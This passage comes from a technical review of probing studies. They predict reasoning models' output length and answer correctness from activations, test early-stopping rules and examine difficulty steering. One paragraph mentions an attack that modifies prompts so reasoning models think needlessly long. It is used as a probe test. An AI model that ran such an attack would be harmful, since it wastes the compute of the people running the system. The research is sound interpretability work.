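A probe that detected only a problem's MATH difficulty level could predict much of the variation in reasoning length, depending on how widely lengths vary within each level. Suppose the five levels are equally common and their average reasoning lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. Predictions based only on the level would have a correlation of 0.82 with actual length if the standard deviation within each level is 1,000 tokens, and 0.58 if it is 2,000 tokens.

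If a probe with an overall correlation of 0.84 predicts each level's average correctly, its correlation within levels is therefore about 0.34 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Sheng and colleagues report no within-level results in the paper or its appendices, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

They also report no text-only baseline for length. Word counts alone predict human-rated difficulty fairly well, so they would probably predict reasoning length too. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) comes closer to comparing activations with text alone. It found that a predictor using the model's own activations was more accurate than separate auxiliary predictors. This suggests that the activations help, but the predictors also differed in design, which may explain part of the improvement.

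In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues tested the probe outside mathematics. They modified 100 general questions with an attack that makes reasoning models think for unnecessarily long, and the probe predicted much longer reasoning for the modified questions. It therefore detects something beyond the difficulty levels in the MATH dataset. However, the attack changes the prompt's text, so a text-only predictor might also detect the change.

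Even the best forecast of response length would be imperfect, because a model that samples its output writes a different amount each time. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) measured this variation by generating 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, half of them with a fixed system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question). The system prompt usually made responses shorter and often made their lengths more consistent. The distribution of lengths for a single prompt can also have a long tail. If five runs take 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000 and 9,000 tokens, the median is 1,500 but the mean is 2,940. A probe trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean, which here is longer than four of the five runs.

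### Foresight on other tasks

If models planned their reasoning in detail, it should be possible to predict more than its length from their activations. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the study's 12 tasks, which included mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. Small nonlinear networks predicted the next few tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning from activations throughout the chain of thought.

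The clearest result on the final answer comes from a parity task, in which the model must say whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The predictor's probability for the correct answer stayed at about 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 0.9. Before then, the activations apparently contained no usable information about the answer.

A model could still forecast the length of its reasoning, because estimating how long a task will take doesn't require knowing its result. A person can tell that adding 60 numbers will take about three times as long as adding 20, without knowing either total. But Xu and colleagues found that early activations also predicted reasoning length poorly on most tasks. The exceptions were parity and finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list. In both, the model works through the input item by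 item, so the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input. The parity sequences had between 5 and 100 digits, so a probe that detected only the length of the prompt could predict reasoning length, and this could be mistaken for evidence of a plan.

Xu and colleagues contrast this with Cycle, a task on which forecasts of reasoning length were unreliable. The model is given a shuffled list of links between points, which form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must say whether one point can be reached from another. It usually follows the links one at a time, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are. That distance is hard to determine without following the links.

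Input length is still informative on Cycle, because longer lists contain longer paths on average. Under the paper's procedure for generating the lists, the number of links should correlate at about 0.76 with the number of steps needed to follow them. An unreliable forecast therefore suggests that the predictor missed some information available in the prompt. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues trained it on a random 5% or 10% of the tokens in each chain of thought, so few of its training examples came from the beginning. Sheng and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their probe only to activations from just before the reasoning.

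The two studies also differ in how much the problems vary. Qwen3-32B wrote about 2,100 characters on average for commonsense questions and about 39,000 for AIME problems. In a mixture of all 12 tasks, a predictor could do well just by recognising the task. Xu and colleagues prevented this by examining each task separately. Examining each MATH level separately would test Sheng and colleagues' probe in a similar way.

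### The effect of the first token

If a model fixed the length of its reasoning in advance, small changes to its text should make little difference to that length. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing only the first token of the reasoning in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These models nearly always begin with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To", and chains of thought that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average.

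This difference could arise simply because the models choose "Okay" for harder problems. Liu and colleagues therefore took the first 200 tokens of a chain of thought, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens that followed on GSM8K.

| Model | Long opening kept | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" | Short opening kept | Changed to "Okay" | Changed to "Alright" |
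|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 | 48 | 510 | 496 |
| Qwen, 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 | 43 | 75 | 62 |
| Llama, 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 | 47 | 235 | 194 |

Replacing an opening "Okay" or "Alright" shortened the remaining reasoning by about 50% to 70%, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. The reasoning shrank less on MATH problems (19% to 41%) and programming problems (5% to 13%). The model seems to keep attending to the first token as it generates later ones. Blocking this attention at the positions where it most affected the next token reduced the difference in length between chains that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%.

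The activation just before the reasoning is the same whichever first token the model then samples. At least in these models, it can determine the average length of the reasoning but not the length of a particular run. Suppose a model begins with "Okay" 70% of the time and then writes 1,500 tokens on average. The rest of the time it begins with "First" and writes 400 on average. The expected length is 0.7 × 1,500 + 0.3 × 400 = 1,170 tokens. A probe could predict this average correctly even if hardly any run came close to it.

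The experiment also suggests that the length probe could work without a representation of length. Sheng and colleagues probed the position where the model computes its first-token probabilities from the final layer's activation, so a probe there could predict longer reasoning on questions where "Okay" is more likely. This would fit the improvement with depth, but it would help the probe only if the first-token probabilities vary enough between questions. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only those probabilities would test this explanation.

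Models also seem to revise their expected length during a response. *How Much is Left?* (2026) fitted a probe to predict the number of remaining tokens throughout a response. The predictions jumped at tokens such as "Wait", which often mark where a model starts to reconsider its work. A plan could allow for such revisions, and the choice of first token could be part of carrying it out. But the pre-generation activation would then contain only an initial length that later text can change substantially.

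### Length, human-rated difficulty and success

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's total output length on AMC competition problems with human-rated difficulty and with the model's success rate. At all three reasoning settings, the model wrote more on problems that people found harder. This relationship was stronger at higher settings, where the model also solved more problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model writes more on problems that are hard for people even when it can reliably solve them, and that output length reflects human difficulty more than the model's own chance of failure.

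But output length also fell as the success rate rose, and this relationship grew stronger at higher settings too. People and models tend to find the same problems hard, so either relationship could produce the other. For example, if the model wrote more only on problems it was likely to get wrong, its output would still be longer on problems that people find hard. The paper plots length against each measure separately, without holding the other fixed.

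A better test would compare problems that the model solves equally often. If output length still rose with human-rated difficulty among them, the model's chance of failure could not explain the increase. Lugoloobi and colleagues used five attempts per problem for this model, which is too few to measure its success rate precisely enough for this comparison. Among problems with the same measured rate, those that people rate as harder would probably have a lower true success rate, so the model's chance of failure could still explain some of the increase.

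Their conclusion is still plausible. A long calculation may be hard for people because it takes many steps, while a model carries out each step reliably and writes them all down. Its reasoning would then get longer as human-rated difficulty rises, without its success rate falling. The model might also have learned from training data that certain kinds of problem have long solutions.

### Forecast, plan or by-product

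The length probe could be detecting a forecast, a plan or a by-product of recognising the type of problem. A forecast is an estimate of the reasoning's length, whether or not the model uses it. A plan is a representation that later computation uses to set the length. If the probe is detecting only a by-product, the activation represents the problem's topic and difficulty, and the probe has learned how much the model usually writes about such problems.

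The by-product explanation assumes the least and fits most of the evidence, including the high correlation across the levels of MATH, the difference vectors and the success on parity. It may also explain why length is predictable for QwQ. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning was redundant and how this varied between runs. It concluded that QwQ and Qwen3 write to their usual length however easily they reach the answer, whereas R1 and its distilled versions write more in runs where they have trouble with the problem. If QwQ's usual length differs between types of problem, recognising the type would be enough to predict the length.

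Evidence for a forecast of reasoning length would have to come from problems of the same type and difficulty. For example, researchers could test whether a probe predicts which of two similar problems will take a model longer, or which of two models will write more about the same problem. A text-only predictor trained on the same lengths would need to do worse than the probe.

A plan must also affect the length. Sheng and colleagues lengthened the reasoning by adding the average of their difference vectors to the activations, and shortened it by subtracting that average. They did this at every position in the reasoning, so the result shows that the direction can influence length while the model is reasoning, but is weaker evidence that the model sets the length beforehand.

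It is hard to show that a model has a plan for the length of its response, even when the prompt specifies one. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow word-count instructions. After training, a probe at the first token of the response predicted the response's length more accurately. The models may have developed a better internal plan, but the probe could also have improved without any change in the representation it reads. A model that follows instructions more closely produces lengths closer to the number in the prompt, so any representation of that number becomes a better predictor of length.

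### Length as an estimate of cost

If each token takes about the same amount of compute, the expected length of the reasoning gives the expected total compute. This helps with scheduling work on shared hardware or warning a user about a long wait. But the value of computation also depends on how much the reasoning improves the answer, which length does not measure.

Suppose a model is expected to write 4,000 tokens of reasoning on each of three problems. It would solve the first without any reasoning, reasoning raises its chance of solving the second from 10% to 90%, and it can't solve the third however long it reasons. Only the second benefits from reasoning, but a perfect forecast of length would be the same for all three.

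*Fuel Gauge* (2026), which studies models that reason about images as well as text, gives a reason to expect a closer link between how long a model reasons and how much it gains from reasoning. Reinforcement learning often rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Once the answer is good enough, more reasoning adds little reward but increases the penalty, so training should favour reasoning that is just long enough. If this worked perfectly, and the penalty matched the real cost of computation, models would stop when the gain from another token no longer justified generating it.

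Expected length would then predict the point at which further reasoning stops being worthwhile. It would not indicate how much the model gained before that point, so it couldn't help decide which of two problems would benefit more from the computation. Also, the penalty is meant to change the model's behaviour and need not match the computation needed to generate the extra tokens.

Models often keep reasoning well after they reach a correct answer. One of Sheng and colleagues' examples asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model grouped the terms into 50 pairs that each add up to −1, which gives −50. It then checked the result by adding the odd and even terms separately and again with a formula, writing 2,253 tokens in total. A probe that predicted this number would have been exactly right about the length of the reasoning, although much of that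 reasoning only confirmed an answer the model already had.

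## Correctness signals during reasoning, and what they add to the text

A model that has reasoned for 2,000 tokens and reached an answer can stop or keep going. An activation from the end of those tokens can reflect the answer and the reasoning that led to it. A probe on the pre-generation activation can't help with this choice, because its score is fixed before the reasoning starts.

Let q be the probability that the current answer is right. If a correct answer is worth 1, stopping now is worth q, so further reasoning can gain at most 1 − q. When q is 0.97, another thousand tokens can't gain more than 0.03, so if saving those tokens is worth 0.04, the model should stop. When q is high, then, a calibrated estimate of it is enough to justify stopping. A low q is much less informative, because at q = 0.1 continuing could gain as much as 0.9 or nothing.

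### Probes on intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and reach another before they finish. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these intermediate answers to label activations partway through the reasoning. They tested QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three mathematics datasets and on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

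They split each chain of thought into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted any answer from each chunk and judged whether it was correct. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe used the last layer's activation at each chunk's last token to predict whether the chunk's answer was correct. The probe could be linear or a small neural network, and the search over settings selected a linear one for many datasets.

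The table shows AUROC for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the expected calibration error in brackets. To calculate this error, researchers group predictions by their probability and average the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers across the groups.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
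| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probe's ranking of answers transfers to new datasets better than its probabilities do. The probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME problems, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Its probabilities on AIME were probably too high, since about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right on MATH and only 35% on AIME.

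A probe can also have a low calibration error when its signal is weak. On KnowLogic, the probe's calibration error was only 0.07, but its Brier score was 0.23, and a constant forecast of the average success rate would get about 0.25. On MATH, its Brier score was 0.14, compared with about 0.18 for a constant forecast.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted probes to activations from earlier in each chunk, before the model had stated that chunk's answer. On MATH, the probes' accuracy peaked at 79%. It was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the end. Accuracy is a poor measure here because always predicting that the answer is correct would be right about 77% of the time, but AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk.

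They interpret the early signal as information about an answer still to come, but it could also be about an answer already given. After a model reaches a correct answer, it often just checks that answer in the next chunk, so a probe at the start of that chunk could predict the outcome by detecting that the previous answer was right. Testing only the first chunk of each chain of thought would rule this out.

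### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to cut the reasoning short. For each MATH problem, they went through the intermediate answers in order and took the first one whose predicted probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. The full chains of thought, limited to 10,000 tokens, were 88.6% accurate. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. The difference of 0.4 points is about two problems out of 500. They compared thresholds on the test problems, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

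Some of this saving requires no probe, because almost any rule that stops a model sooner will save tokens if the model usually reasons for too long. The probe should therefore be compared with a rule that always stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. With about the same number of tokens, stopping by the probe gave 87.4% accuracy and the fixed rule gave about 82.5%.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found a similar advantage for a probe that predicted which answer the model would give and stopped the reasoning when that answer appeared settled. Stopping this way lost less accuracy than cutting every chain of thought at a fixed percentage of its length, including on datasets the probe had not trained on. The comparison was demanding because the fixed cuts used the chain's full length, which is unknown while the model is still writing.

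These results show that the probes can detect when particular chains of thought have gone on long enough. They don't show that the information is available only in the activations, because neither fixed rule uses what the model has written. A reader of the text might also notice that the model has checked the same answer twice.

### Predictability along the chain of thought

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that predictions of success seemed to get worse as the model wrote more. He fitted probes after 4, 8, 16 and up to 512 reasoning tokens on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy (levels 1 and 2) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). AUROC averaged 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 past the first hundred and then declined.

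The decline occurs because models finish easy problems sooner. The chains of thought that reach 256 or 512 tokens are therefore mostly about hard problems, and a probe can no longer score well by telling easy problems from hard ones. Only 566 of the 1,500 chains reached 512 tokens. When David examined easy and hard problems separately, the probe's accuracy was nearly constant along the chain of thought.

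The same mixture of problems explains much of the high score at the start. Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model in the study, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A score that only separated easy problems from hard ones would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.77. Within each group, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. After 32 tokens, these rose to 0.84 and 0.76.

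The 512-token limit is another problem. The success rates imply about 620 failures, and 566 responses reached the limit, so many failures may be responses that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. To the extent that they are, the probe was predicting length, and the results on first tokens suggest that length is partly predictable from how a chain of thought opens.

Predictability may also develop differently in different models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tracked a probe's average error scores for correct and incorrect solutions to MATH problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the two averages was widest at the first step, at 0.41. For Qwen2.5-7B, it started at 0.11 and grew to 0.38. A growing gap gives a stopping rule a reason to check the probe again later, since later checks add little when the signal is already complete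 at the first step.

### Two answers to the same question

A probe applied during reasoning can predict correctness by recognising hard questions, just as a pre-generation probe can. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 answers. But it gives a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question equal scores, so it does no better than guessing at telling them apart.

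Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a stronger test. The question's topic, wording, length and difficulty are identical, so the probe has to detect something about how each attempt is going. No pre-generation probe could pass this test, because the activation it reads is the same for every attempt. The comparison covers only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It also doesn't control for the text of the attempt, which may already look wrong to a reader.

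Yuan and colleagues compared a probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using five solutions to each of 50 problems. The scores were clearly higher for wrong solutions in three of four models, but barely differed in Qwen2.5-14B. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. The probe read complete solutions, so the test doesn't show how early the difference appears.

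They also compared the probe with a word-count classifier after just the first step, before any error was visible. The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 and the classifier 0.590, and they conclude that the model conceals what it knows. However, the classifier used only the text of the first step, while an activation at that point also reflects the question. A fairer comparison would give a stronger classifier the question as well.

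### A probe against readers of the same text

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran a more careful comparison. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped: it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Each question, drawn from a synthetic logic task, gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

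In an earlier version of the test, the probe had access to everything up to the line with the final answer. By then, 56% of the answers in one set had stated the correct conclusion, so the probe's predictions could have relied on a conclusion already in the text. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens. He fixed the rule for choosing this cut-off before generating the data and applied it without looking at which answers were correct.

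The table gives results for a set of 599 questions and a later set of 1,164 harder ones. "Token confidence" is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The question features include prompt length and the number of proof steps. DeBERTa and Qwen2.5-1.5B are language models that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the question and the same 48 tokens.

| Predictor | AUROC, 599 questions | AUROC, 1,164 questions | Right answer scored higher in same-question pairs (1,164 questions) |
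|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.758 | 0.683 | 74% |
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Token confidence and question features | – | 0.681 | 52% |
| Word counts | 0.641 | – | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 62% |

On the 599 questions, the probe does far better than token confidence and clearly better than word counts, but DeBERTa matches it. The activations therefore appear to contain information missing from the text only when the probe is compared with the weaker baselines. DeBERTa's result depends on the grading, though. Some responses give more than one final answer, and when Kirin graded the first instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe rose slightly to 0.777, with only 29 answers graded wrong. On the larger set, which used first answers throughout, DeBERTa again matched the probe.

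Difficulty explains much of the probe's success across questions. On the 1,164 questions, a baseline using token confidence and question features did as well as the probe. Adding the activations to this baseline raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain may be due to chance. The baseline also had an advantage it would lack on new questions, because its question features included which option was correct.

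The same-question pairs show that the probe detects more than difficulty. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. But word counts performed equally well, so the difference between right and wrong attempts is also visible in the text.

Kirin then looked for what the probe was detecting. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs and in 52% of the rest, so it seems mostly to detect attempts that are about to answer too quickly. Such attempts might well benefit from more reasoning, but that would require a separate test.

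The result may not hold on other datasets or models. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals included chance (50%). The probe also adds little if there is time to finish several attempts. Adding the early probe made no measurable difference to a baseline that already used the length and token confidence of four finished answers and how many of them agreed.

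Activations have a clearer advantage over the text when the model has the answer long before writing it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used activations to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, correct or not. Linear probes on a single activation did little better than chance, so they used probes that take a weighted average over all the activations so far. For comparison, they had a Gemini model read the same partial reasoning and identify which answer, if any, the text indicated.

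On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the reader matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved almost together for DeepSeek-R1, but a moderate gap remained between them for GPT-OSS.

The reader was instructed to give no answer if the text didn't yet contain enough to determine one, which discouraged it from solving the question itself. So the gap on MMLU shows that the models' activations contained an answer the models had not yet written down. That answer may still have been easy to predict from the question and the text, since a strong model could have answered many of these questions.

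### What activations add to a strong baseline

A probe and a reader can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, in which case using both would be better than using either. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly. They built the best predictor they could without activations, added a probe's score, and took the difference:

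gain = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline)

The baseline combined five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the model's token probabilities together with its consistency across samples, and the prompt. A separate logistic regression scored each kind, and another combined the scores. The version with activations had one extra score but was otherwise identical, including the questions held out for testing.

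The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, a recall task, the model had to name catalogue entries for attack techniques or software weaknesses, and a response was wrong if it included an identifier that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
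| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with the full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.944, but the identifiers in the response reached 0.983 without them, and adding the activations barely improved on that. On multiple choice, the activations were less accurate alone but added more.

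The two tasks differ less than the raw gains make them look, because an AUROC of 0.989 leaves little room for improvement. Adding the activations closes about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for both models on recall, and 16% to 17% on multiple choice when the baseline includes the full response. By this measure, the activations help modestly and fairly consistently.

Llama often explains its choice, and including the explanation in the baseline's text cut the gain by a third (last row of the table). The baseline's text predictors were still word and character counts, so using a language model to read the responses might reduce the gain further. Li and colleagues studied short, finished responses and took the activation from the answer itself. Activations from the middle of a long chain of thought could add more, because there is no finished answer to read yet, or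 less, because there is more text.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found gains just as small for factual questions. Using activations raised accuracy in predicting correctness by at most 3 percentage points over using features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper argues that this is to be expected because correctness depends on the world, so the model need not represent it, whereas refusing is the model's own decision and must be represented in its activations at some point.

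### Hidden-state trajectories and length

Instead of reading one activation, researchers can study how activations change over the whole chain of thought. If h₀, h₁, …, h_T are activations from one layer at regular intervals, they trace a path, and its directness is

D = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

or the distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. A straight path has a directness of 1.

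Harder problems have less direct paths, which could mean that the model is wandering or only that the paths are longer. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, point out that longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. In a random walk, for example, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000. Since models write more on harder problems, directness would fall with difficulty even if the kind of computation stayed the same.

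To remove this effect, they regressed directness on the logarithm of the length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. They estimated difficulty by applying item response theory to the results of 32 language models, so it is difficulty for models rather than for people. They compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models without reasoning training.

On programming problems from Codeforces, the median correlation for the reasoning models changed from −0.73 to +0.41, meaning that the paths on harder problems were more direct for their length. The median for the ordinary models was −0.04. In mathematics, little correlation remained for either group, with medians of +0.05 and −0.11. On logic puzzles, both groups had moderate correlations (+0.26 and +0.24), so reasoning training made no visible difference.

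A correlation that changes sign after a correction is somewhat suspect, because an imperfect correction can leave part of the length effect or remove too much. The difference between reasoning and ordinary models on Codeforces remained under four ways of correcting for length, but its size varied. So after correcting for length, some relationship between difficulty and the course of the computation remains in programming, but very little remains in mathematics, the subject of most difficulty probes. Probes on the pre-generation activation did not show this difference between models, which suggests that it arises while the model writes.

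*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured how far activations move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change the activation most. In reasoning models, the movement was larger in correct solutions, mainly on mathematics and science. Token count was a competitive predictor of correctness, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, the movement still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, so it isn't only a measure of length. It could still reflect what the model writes, since text that changes direction often will also move the activations more.

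### Correctness and the gain from continuing

An estimate of whether the current answer is right leaves out two other quantities that determine the gain from continuing. Let r be the chance that further reasoning would replace a wrong answer with a right one, and d the chance that it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The expected gain in accuracy is

(1 − q)r − qd

A correctness probe estimates only q, which is 0.2 for both the painter's birth year and the six-digit multiplication in the earlier example. The two questions differ in r, which is close to 1 for the multiplication and close to zero for the birth year. If d is zero, continuing gains almost 0.8 on the multiplication and almost nothing on the birth year.

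A stopping rule that uses only q would let the model keep reasoning about the painter until the tokens ran out. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives its rule two ways to stop. The rule can return the current answer when more reasoning seems unnecessary, or pass the question on when the question seems unsolvable within the budget. Distinguishing a question the model can't solve within the budget from one that needs more time requires evidence about r, such as whether the model's answers are still changing.

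Confident mistakes cause the opposite error, stopping too early. If the probe gives 0.95 to a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.9 stops the reasoning even if the model would have corrected the answer 60% of the time. Even with a calibrated probe, 5% of the answers scored 0.95 are wrong, and the model would have corrected some of them. A probe trained on easier problems will stop too early more often, because its probabilities are likely to be too high on hard problems, where further reasoning may matter most.

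Reasoning that won't change the answer has no value, so knowing whether an answer is settled can be more useful for deciding when to stop than knowing whether it is correct. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe was confident about the model's final choice. Without estimating whether that choice was right, they saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Once an answer is settled, continuing the same chain of thought is pointless, but a fresh start might still do better, and predicting that is a separate task.

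*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that detecting errors is not enough. In this study, Qwen3 and Olmo models asked a question about their own partial solution, answered it and rewrote the uncertain step. The researchers intervened in this way when a probe's estimate of the chance of success was low and a separate model that grades reasoning steps also gave a low score. This selected errors well, since 51% of the 539 selected cases were wrong beforehand, compared with 21% when the researchers intervened on MATH problems without using the probe.

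The intervention still raised accuracy by a net of only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points in the cases that had been wrong and fell by 7.4 points in those that had been right. When the benefit and the harm are equal, intervening helps only if more than half of the selected cases are wrong, and here only 51% were.

Yuan and colleagues went further and assumed perfect detection of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B solved 60% of their test problems on the first attempt. Asking it to revise every answer reduced this to 57%, and asking it to revise only the wrong answers raised it to just 61%. The model could solve many of the problems it had missed, since at least one of 12 fresh attempts was correct on 88% of the full set. A majority vote over those attempts, which doesn't use the probe, was right on 75%.

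## What happens when the difficulty signal is changed

Changing a model's activations can test whether it uses the difficulty information that probes detect, but the results so far conflict. Pushing activations towards "harder" made some models write more and another write less, and in one experiment it had no effect on length.

### When a signal is a representation

In machine learning, any internal state of a network can count as a representation, but philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

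The last condition helps explain failures. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

Harding proposes an experiment for each of the last two conditions. Removing only this information from the activations should make the model worse at its task. Correcting the information where it is wrong should make the model better. A good probe score satisfies only the condition about information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

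A test of whether a model misrepresents difficulty would start with problems that look harder than they are, such as the technical-sounding polygon question in Easy2Hard-Bench. If the activations represent the question as hard and the model uses this signal, it should reason for too long. Lowering the signal should then shorten the reasoning without making the answer worse. None of the steering studies looks for such misjudged problems, so their evidence is mainly about whether models use the signal.

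Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adds that the system must be able to use the information in a way that fits its content. Someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk isn't using what it shows about the streets. The behaviour that fits a difficulty signal is less clear, since a model could respond to a hard problem by thinking longer, switching to code or giving up. Yetman also points out that the effect of a representation depends on the procedure that uses it. For example, a person who reads a map upside down will reliably get lost. Longer and shorter outputs could therefore both indicate that a model uses the difficulty signal, which makes almost any result easy to explain afterwards. An experiment is more convincing if researchers predict the direction of the effect in advance and show that random changes of the same size have less effect.

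### Adding a difficulty vector to reasoning models

The table summarises four experiments that pushed activations towards "harder".

| Study | Model | Intervention | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | reasoning models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | add a difference of means at every layer | usually longer | slightly higher in mathematics |
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | add the weights of a difficulty probe | longer, often through repetition | mostly lower |
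| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | rescale eight attention heads | shorter | not reported |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | add the weights of a difficulty probe, fitted after removing the effect of length | unchanged | not reported |

Sheng and colleagues changed the activation hₗ at every layer l to

hₗ + λrₗ

where rₗ is the average of their four difference vectors, which run from level 1 of MATH to each harder level. The strength λ ranged from −0.2 to 0.2.

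Even at these small strengths, the additions accumulate, because each layer adds its output to the existing activation. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has 28 layers. If rₗ were the same at every layer and later layers passed the additions on unchanged, λ = 0.2 would shift the final activation by 5.6 times rₗ. If rₗ instead grew steadily from near zero, the shift would be about 2.9 times the size of rₗ at the final layer. Either way, the shift would be larger than the average natural gap between easy and harder problems.

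Positive steering raised accuracy by 0 to 5.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics datasets. The largest gains were on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. With eight attempts at each problem, a gain of 5.8 points is 14 more correct attempts out of 240, and the standard error of such a difference from sampling noise alone is up to 4.4 points. On the other two datasets, no gain was larger than 0.83 points. The paper also seems to report results at a favourable steering strength for each model, which would exaggerate the gains.

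The effects were larger on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and on the code-execution part of LiveCodeBench. The three numbers in each cell are for λ = −0.2, 0 and 0.2.

| Model and test | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
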